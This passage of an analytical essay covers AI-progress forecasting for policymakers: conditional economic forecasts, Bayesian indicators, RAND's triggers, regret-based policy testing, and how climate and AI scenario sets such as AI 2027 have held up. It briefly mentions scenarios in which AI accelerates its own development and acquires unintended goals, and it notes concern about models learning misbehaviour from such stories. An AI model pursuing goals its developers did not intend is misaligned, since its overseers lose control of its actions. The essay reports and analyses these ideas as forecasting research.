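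The median also doesn't show how unsure the economists were. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that under rapid progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1 to 7 percent, much wider than the gap between any two columns of the table. AI experts gave a median of 5.3 percent. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, which would double the economy every two and a half years.

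The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the dispute is mainly about what capable AI does to an economy, so forecasting questions written for a finance ministry should include some about adoption and prices.

**Do the answers fit together?** A person's overall expectation should equal the average of their expectations in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The average economist gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 to moderate and 14.0 to rapid. For productivity growth in 2030 this gives

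0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.5 + 0.140 × 3.2 ≈ 2.4 percent

but the median answer without any assumption was 2.0. The researchers checked each person's answers for consistency, and these are medians, so this isn't proof of a mistake. My guess is that some people gave a familiar baseline when asked about the economy in general, and only thought hard about AI when a scenario made them.

The difference between two conditional forecasts does not necessarily isolate the effect of AI. The headline figure of 10 million lost jobs comes from such a comparison. Participation falls by 7 percentage points by 2050 under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. Applied to about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round down. But a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, such as more investment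 or a more intense rivalry with China. The researchers acknowledge this and call the gap an estimate of moving between scenarios, not of AI's effect alone.

A condition can also leave out a factor that affects the outcome. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* asks forecasters to suppose that AI stops improving on benchmarks. The factors listed beside the question include the possibility that costs keep falling anyway, so that models as good as today's become cheap enough to run for hours. Jobs could then disappear in a world that would count as slow under every capability scenario.

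### How much should one observation change the odds?

Officials who watch for signs of a scenario need to know how far each sign should move them. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if fast) / P(observation if slow)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an official considers two scenarios, fast and slow AI progress, and gives the fast one a 40 percent chance, so its odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The observable is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system can complete month-long software projects alone about half the time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, that happens in early 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that happens shortly after the deadline. The official might reasonably give the milestone an 80 percent chance in the fast scenario and a 20 percent chance in the slow one.

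If it happens, the odds become 0.67 × 80/20 = 2.67, a probability of 73 percent. If it doesn't, they become 0.67 × 20/80 = 0.17, or 14 percent.

Another indicator is whether the largest training run of 2027 uses more compute than the largest of 2026, which is almost certain in both scenarios.

| | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Fast scenario, if it happens | Fast scenario, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
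| AI completes month-long projects | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Largest training run grows | 99% | 95% | 41% | 12% |

If compute grows, the official's estimate rises from 40 to 41 percent. A decline would change it much more, but the official gives that less than a 4 percent chance. On average, the first indicator shifts the estimate by about 29 points and the second, compute, by 2. A measurement's reliability is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute among the most robust signals available, meaning consistent and independent, but an official could follow them for years and learn almost nothing about which scenario was under way.

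One easy mistake with this arithmetic is to count the same evidence twice. If AI also reaches a high score on a programming test, and the official gives that a likelihood ratio of 4 as well, the estimate rises to 91 percent. That is too high, because both observations measure programming and the second adds little once the first is known.

The other error is misjudging how likely the milestone was in the slow scenario. If its real chance there was 60 percent, the observation should have moved the official only from 40 to 47 percent. This error is realistic, because forecasters have tended to give AI milestones too low a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares forecasts with results on three tests of AI, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had put the probability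 of the scores AI reached at 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Domain experts did better, with 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. A planner who relies on similar judgements could sound the alarm over progress that is compatible with a slow future.

It helps to write the likelihoods down before the result is known, because a milestone can seem inevitable once it has been reached.

### RAND's triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts as inputs to scenarios. Planners should pick futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, particularly those that nobody has prepared for yet, and then track evidence about which one is coming. Their list of indicators is organised by the disputes that each one could help to settle:

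| What to watch | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of unfamiliar reasoning | Whether current methods can reach general reasoning |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity statistics, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How quickly capable AI changes the economy |
| Cost of training runs, and whether ability keeps rising with it | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
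| Performance in hacking, biology and autonomous operations | Whether AI's knowledge has become a practical danger |

Indicators like these go out of date quickly. The review's table puts the best models of early 2026 well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while an earlier chapter reports scores of roughly 85 and 70 percent for two leading models. The discrepancy may come from how RAND wrote the review. RAND discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This process is in tension with the review's own recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and it is a reason to check striking claims against the original studies.

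The review gives two examples of triggers, events that should make planners revise any scenario that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Elsewhere the review expresses doubts about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance once AI crosses them. The two passages are compatible if a trigger obliges officials to meet and reconsider but doesn't dictate what they decide. I think that is the sensible reading, although a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore.

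Neither trigger has clearly been met as of December 2026. Leading systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but this doesn't show that they can complete projects lasting several weeks. If a two-week project counts as 80 hours, the 12-hour task length of February 2026 had to double about 2.7 times to reach that. This would take until October 2026 if it doubled every three months, and until September 2027 if it doubled every seven.

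Those dates assume a 50 percent success rate, but the trigger doesn't specify one. At an 80 percent success rate, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed tasks of only 3.1 hours in spring 2026. Extrapolating from there at the same two doubling rates gives mid-2027 and early 2029. An official using this trigger would first have to choose a success rate.

The research trigger is even vaguer. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 AI had reportedly made programming and machine learning research much more productive, while people still set the direction and proposed new hypotheses. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but research involves more than writing code. If researchers spend 40 percent of their time programming and AI takes over all of it, automation is complete by share of code but only 40 percent by share of working time, which isn't enough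 to meet the trigger.

Only the companies can measure this properly, because they know how many experiments AI agents run, how long these last, how often they fail and which problems researchers hand over to the agents. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to start recording these figures in a standard format now, even if privately, so that they could share them with regulators later. They also doubt that annual assessments would be fast enough if progress is rapid, and compare the monitoring they propose to quantitative finance, where many imperfect signals are updated constantly.

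Different policies should rely on different evidence. Safety rules should take effect before a model's release, based on what it can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research and infrastructure takes years to produce results and shouldn't stop and start with each new forecast. Help for workers can follow observed job losses, provided that the programs to deliver it already exist.

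### Testing a policy in every future

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the steps that the Government Office for Science recommends for testing a plan against scenarios. For each scenario, a team works out how it would meet its objectives, where its plan would fail, and what it would have to measure to know that the scenario was arriving. The team then looks for adaptations that recur across several scenarios, and separates those it can make now from those that depend on persuading others. Finally, it considers whether its own proposal makes any of the scenarios more likely.

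A scheme that retrains office workers who lose their jobs to AI would have much idle capacity in Slow Burn, because few people need it. It works well in Augmented Growth, because firms are expanding and people can learn to supervise AI or move to new roles. It struggles in Transformation Economy, where only half of displaced workers find new jobs. It largely fails in Take-Off, because by the time someone has retrained for another kind of office work, AI does that better too.

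Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism. Retraining assumes that disruption unfolds over years and that comparable jobs exist when the course ends, and a sudden wave of automation could break both assumptions. They point out that the alternatives, such as better unemployment insurance and benefits that move with workers between jobs, take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass job losses before starting would be too late.

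In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining, compared with 37.4 percent for a universal basic income and 13.7 percent for a job guarantee. As Sarma and colleagues recommend, the survey also tied conditional forecasts to choices by asking respondents to estimate what each of six policies would change if the government adopted it on its own. Under rapid AI progress, they expected retraining to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point in 2030. Forecast participation that year is 61.5 percent under slow progress and 59.3 percent under rapid progress, so retraining would recover less than half of the difference. Respondents gave the government only a 10 percent chance of adopting it.

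Robust decision-making, a method that RAND researchers developed for problems such as climate and water planning, turns the stress test into a calculation. Instead of looking for the policy that is best in the likeliest future, analysts look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. One way to measure this is regret, the gap between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any policy could have achieved there. These invented figures, in billions of pounds of net benefit, show how it works:

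| | Few jobs lost | Gradual job losses | Sudden job losses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retraining | −1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Permanent income support | −4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Some retraining, plus a benefits system that can expand quickly | −2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The mixed policy is not the best choice in any column, but it is never more than £2 billion worse than the best. Retraining looks very good if job losses are gradual, but it is £9 billion worse than the best choice if they are sudden.

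In practice, analysts run each policy through thousands of simulated futures, varying factors such as how fast AI displaces workers and how many vacancies remain, and then search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails. They might find, for example, that retraining loses money whenever more than a tenth of office workers lose their jobs within two years. They can then write a scenario around those conditions, instead of writing the scenarios first and testing the policy against them. The threshold also gives the government a numerical indicator to monitor, chosen because crossing it would change what the government should do.

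Analysts who compare policies by regret still need to judge how likely each future is. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance to few job losses, 15 percent to gradual losses and 5 percent to sudden ones should choose retraining, because its expected benefit is about £0.15 billion, while the mixed policy has an expected loss of £0.45 billion. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include, because a single sufficiently bad one can determine which policy comes out best.

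Sarma and colleagues make a version of this argument about AGI in general. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early still has useful experts and testing facilities. But premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure. Taken far enough, the appeal to catastrophe would justify almost any spending. They propose separating investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the ability to evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only on a short or a long one, and reviewing the second kind as the indicators change.

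## How well have scenarios matched what happened?

Climate researchers have published scenarios since the 1990s, so they can compare the early years of several sets with actual emissions. Global emissions have mostly stayed inside the projected ranges, but both ends of the SSP range now look unrealistic. AI scenarios are much newer, and parts of some sets went out of date within a year or two.

### The climate record

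Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the SSP scenarios and the new set that replaces them through the same simple climate model. Central estimates of warming in 2100 range from 1.5 to 4.7°C in the old set and from 1.6 to 3.3°C in the new one. In the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with 55 billion in the new top scenario. The new top scenario could still bring 4.4°C of warming if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive.

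The lowest of the old scenarios, SSP1-1.9, also failed to match what happened, because emissions did not start to fall rapidly in 2020. In the lowest new scenario, carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100 are almost three times as high as in SSP1-1.9, and warming peaks at around 1.8°C before falling back towards 1.5°C.

The top scenario did more damage because people took it for a prediction. Its predecessor, RCP8.5, was the only one of the four RCPs with no climate policy, so researchers who needed a scenario without climate policy used it and often labelled it "business as usual". Many readers took this to mean the path the world was on. In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and that its designers had meant it as an unlikely, high-risk case.

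The label also exaggerates the progress made since then. SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the path of current policies. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that gap to real progress on emissions and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely, so measuring progress from SSP5-8.5 overstates it more than twofold. The new set of scenarios could lead to the same mistake, since its "medium" scenario extends the policies of 2025, and its designers already warn people not to treat it as the most likely one.

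Early agreement with the data has been a poor guide to which scenario the world is following. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues found that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive SRES scenario. China was industrialising rapidly at the time, and emissions growth slowed markedly in the 2010s. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues reported that cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 matched RCP8.5 to within 1 percent. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on very uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway.

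Matthew Burgess and colleagues found that emissions between 2005 and 2017 were lower than in the baseline scenarios without climate policy, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed. In most pathways, the updated SSPs project income per person in 2100 to be 10 to 25 percent lower than before. SSP2 now projects 9.9 billion people that year, about a billion more than before.

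The narratives are harder to score than the numbers. Keywan Riahi, who coordinated the work on the SSPs, says in *Scientists long ago envisioned the end of climate cooperation* (MacNamara, 2025) that the world has largely followed SSP3, "Regional Rivalry", in recent years. Trade barriers, nationalism and disappointing growth fit that narrative. But population projections are well below SSP3's, and solar power, wind and batteries have become far cheaper than in that pathway.

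The world therefore seems to have combined SSP3's politics with technology from a more optimistic pathway, a combination that none of the five narratives describes. The SSPs' designers did outline the possibility of an SSP3 world moving to SSP4's corner of the framework, but none of the seven new emissions scenarios uses SSP4.

### How quickly AI scenario sets age

The British Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios after less than three years, and its notes on the changes show what had gone out of date. The low end of its original capability scale was AI that only answers requests under human supervision. By early 2026, agents were carrying out long software tasks on their own, so half of the original 32 combinations assumed AI less capable than what already existed.

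The Government Office for Science also turned "AI Disappoints" into "Slow Burn", because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if capability stopped improving, companies would keep finding new ways to build AI into products. ChatGPT had already grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. The 2023 scenarios did better on geopolitics. None of them had much global cooperation, and since then the United States has put growth ahead of safety in its AI policy and China has taken the lead in open-weight models.

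Some revisions corrected the reasoning and had little to do with events. The Office raised the adoption score of "Transformation Economy" from 3 to 5 because it decided that widespread job losses would require most firms to use AI. That was equally true in 2023. Other changes make the two editions hard to compare. "Open Frontier" scores 1 for capability, while its predecessor, "AI 'Wild West'", scored 3, but the new scale starts from more capable AI, so the lower score doesn't mean the Office expects weaker AI.

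The OECD's "stalls" trajectory became outdated even faster, as METR's measure of task length had already passed the trajectory's value for 2030 by February 2026. Individual forecasters also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of task length for the whole year already looked too low in early March.

Scenarios that project slow progress fail first because AI rarely loses an ability it has shown. Nobody can rule out the accelerating scenario in the same way until 2030, so a set of AI scenarios tends to look more conservative than its builders intended.

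The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025, and some of their markers can already be checked. One of them, "quick AI uptake", means more than a billion weekly users. The world has almost certainly passed that level, since ChatGPT alone had 800 million in late 2025 and more than a billion people use AI today.

The marker for economically useful agents is harder to judge. It requires AI to complete common office tasks of more than five steps "reliably", and to reach roughly human level on every relevant test of agents. Leading systems can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which involve far more than five steps. But an agent that gets one payroll run in five wrong is not reliable, and the Centre doesn't say what success rate counts as reliable.

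The Centre for Future Generations chose the RE-Bench score as its marker for automated AI research, its most consequential parameter. Gradual progress implied a score of about 0.8 to 0.85 in 2025, and the Take-off scenario implied 1.21. Early results from 2025 did little to distinguish the two, which makes this the hardest of the Centre's markers to interpret. Testers ran newer models on only some of the seven problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no improvement, and o4-mini's better result seemed to come largely from one problem.

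The Plateau storyline correctly predicted how AI would be trained and used in 2026, but wrongly predicted that progress would stall. In the version that Özcan and colleagues published, most AI chips that year go to training models by trial and error against automatic checkers, and coding agents become routine in software teams. Both happened. The storyline then has the training method failing to generalise, funding drying up, and progress flattening by late 2026. In reality, the annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had been growing about tenfold a year, and by November many forecasters were predicting that advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had previously expected.

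### Two detailed storylines

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year account of how AI could develop. It described popular chatbots, enormous investment and American restrictions on chip exports to China. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged it remarkably accurate but listed some misses. The export restrictions came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

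Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. There is also a selection problem, because people remember the 2021 story for having done well and have forgotten others from that time that did badly.

*AI 2027* has had closer scrutiny, mostly from its own writers. Kokotajlo's group graded it in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It expressed each result as a pace, where 100 percent means that events kept up with the story. These are some of the results:

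| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on the programming test had been 72 percent when the story came out, so the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted one. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress on the test. They expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent. But they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

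The group put the overall pace at about 65 percent. It averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 percent. The group rated most of the qualitative predictions as on pace, but admitted that some had been easy because they were already true when the story came out.

The story's take-off runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of that speed, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about 32 to 51 months after publication.

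In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, which would put the start of the take-off between spring and autumn 2027. The group had removed the old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores, one of the worst misses, so part of the rise may reflect the new list and not faster progress. The story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. The next part, in which the Chinese government consolidates its AI companies into one effort, had not happened, and the largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

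An outside check from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, got a different result, finding the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. One of the lowest scores, 17 percent for how much AI speeds up software research, is misleadingly low. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that it was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

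The good grades so far are weak evidence for the most important part of the story. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in spending, revenue and programming skill. The 2025 results don't test the later claims that AI will speed up its own development enormously and acquire goals nobody intended. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the particular goals the AIs develop in the story had perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance, because any specific answer would be unlikely. Even a mostly accurate storyline would therefore get many details wrong.

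Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. Before publication, the median date for the "intelligence explosion" had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's date for AGI was around 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the story. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

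In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi disagrees with the latest shift, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worrying that some people are now overreacting. The group pushed its dates out by two years and then reversed the change, all within about 20 months, so an official should probably not base a plan on any one of them.

### The dispute over the model

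*AI 2027* relied partly on a model that extrapolated METR's task lengths. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of it. In one version of the model, each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before, as in the OECD's accelerating trajectory. Task length then becomes infinite after the same amount of time whether AI starts from tasks of one minute or one hour. What AI can do today, the best-measured input, therefore hardly affects the forecast date.

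Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500, but maintained that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argued that people can't avoid acting on some guess about AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school must consider committing years and money to a career that AI might cut short, so a rough explicit estimate is better than an unstated one. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't show whether this model improves on a guess.

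The group later accepted much of the technical point. In its August 2026 update, it lists as a major weakness that people disagree about how much the trend in task length will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030 when the model's was December 2028, and Lifland now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The update adds a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months and gives spring 2028. But if today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it takes about 8.9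 doublings and the date is 2030. The full model adds further feedback and gives earlier dates. Still, the simple version's date depends on current uplift, which programmers have misjudged, as in the trial where AI slowed them down while they believed it was helping.

Gary Marcus, a retired neuroscience professor and prominent critic of AI companies, dismissed the whole scenario as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). That would be a fair description of the plot, but the revenue and benchmark figures were specific enough for anyone to check, which is not true of most scenario sets.

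### What scenario exercises do to judgement

Scenarios can affect how people judge the future even if they never come true. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, including the secession of Quebec. As the experts worked through more specific versions of each outcome, they raised their estimates of its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes seem to find it easier to imagine how each future could come about.

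This is the practical drawback of the conjunction error, in which people find a detailed story likelier than a vague one. But the same error can be useful. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Schoemaker argued that vivid detail makes neglected futures believable, which offsets some of this overconfidence.

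Later experiments found other benefits. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that a full scenario exercise made management students less likely to change their choice when the same decision was described in different words. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experienced practitioners judging long-term investments in freight transport. Seeing a single scenario raised or lowered their opinion of an investment, depending on how the investment fared in that scenario, but had no consistent effect on their confidence. Practitioners who considered several scenarios were more inclined to choose flexible options.

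That last result supports using a set of scenarios instead of one. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* may come to favour whatever would help in that scenario, while one who also reads Slow Burn has a reason to keep options open. None of these experiments followed the decisions long enough to show whether they turned out well, so they are evidence about how people think at the time, not about whether policy improves.

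### When a published scenario changes the future

Scenario builders who disclaim prediction can answer any mismatch by saying that they predicted nothing. The British Office expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios, so no single event could prove the set wrong. But builders still commit to a range and to certain combinations of drivers, and people can check both. Warming of 3°C would fall inside both climate sets, but it would count more in favor of the new one, whose range is about half as wide and therefore harder to satisfy.

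A scenario can be useful without being accurate. Shell's planners placed the oil shock two years too late, but their scenarios still helped the company. Scenarios can also mislead when used legitimately, as when researchers used RCP8.5 to study extreme heat and readers drew the wrong conclusion about where emissions were heading.

Checking a scenario against events is harder when publishing it affects the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It started as a description, but the semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its planning. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Forecasts of AGI could also be self-fulfilling, by attracting money and talent.

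*AI 2027* might have such an effect on politics. US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. The story warns about that race, but an official could also read it as a reason to speed up. There is no evidence so far that it changed American policy in either direction. Some people also worry that AI models learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving AI in their training data. Kokotajlo's group replied in July 2025 with a post titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

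A scenario can also look wrong because people heeded its warning. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI down, for example, it would look like a failed prediction. Kokotajlo's group has since clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Making the forecasts explicitly conditional is clearer, but nobody will be able to score them if governments or companies do slow down.
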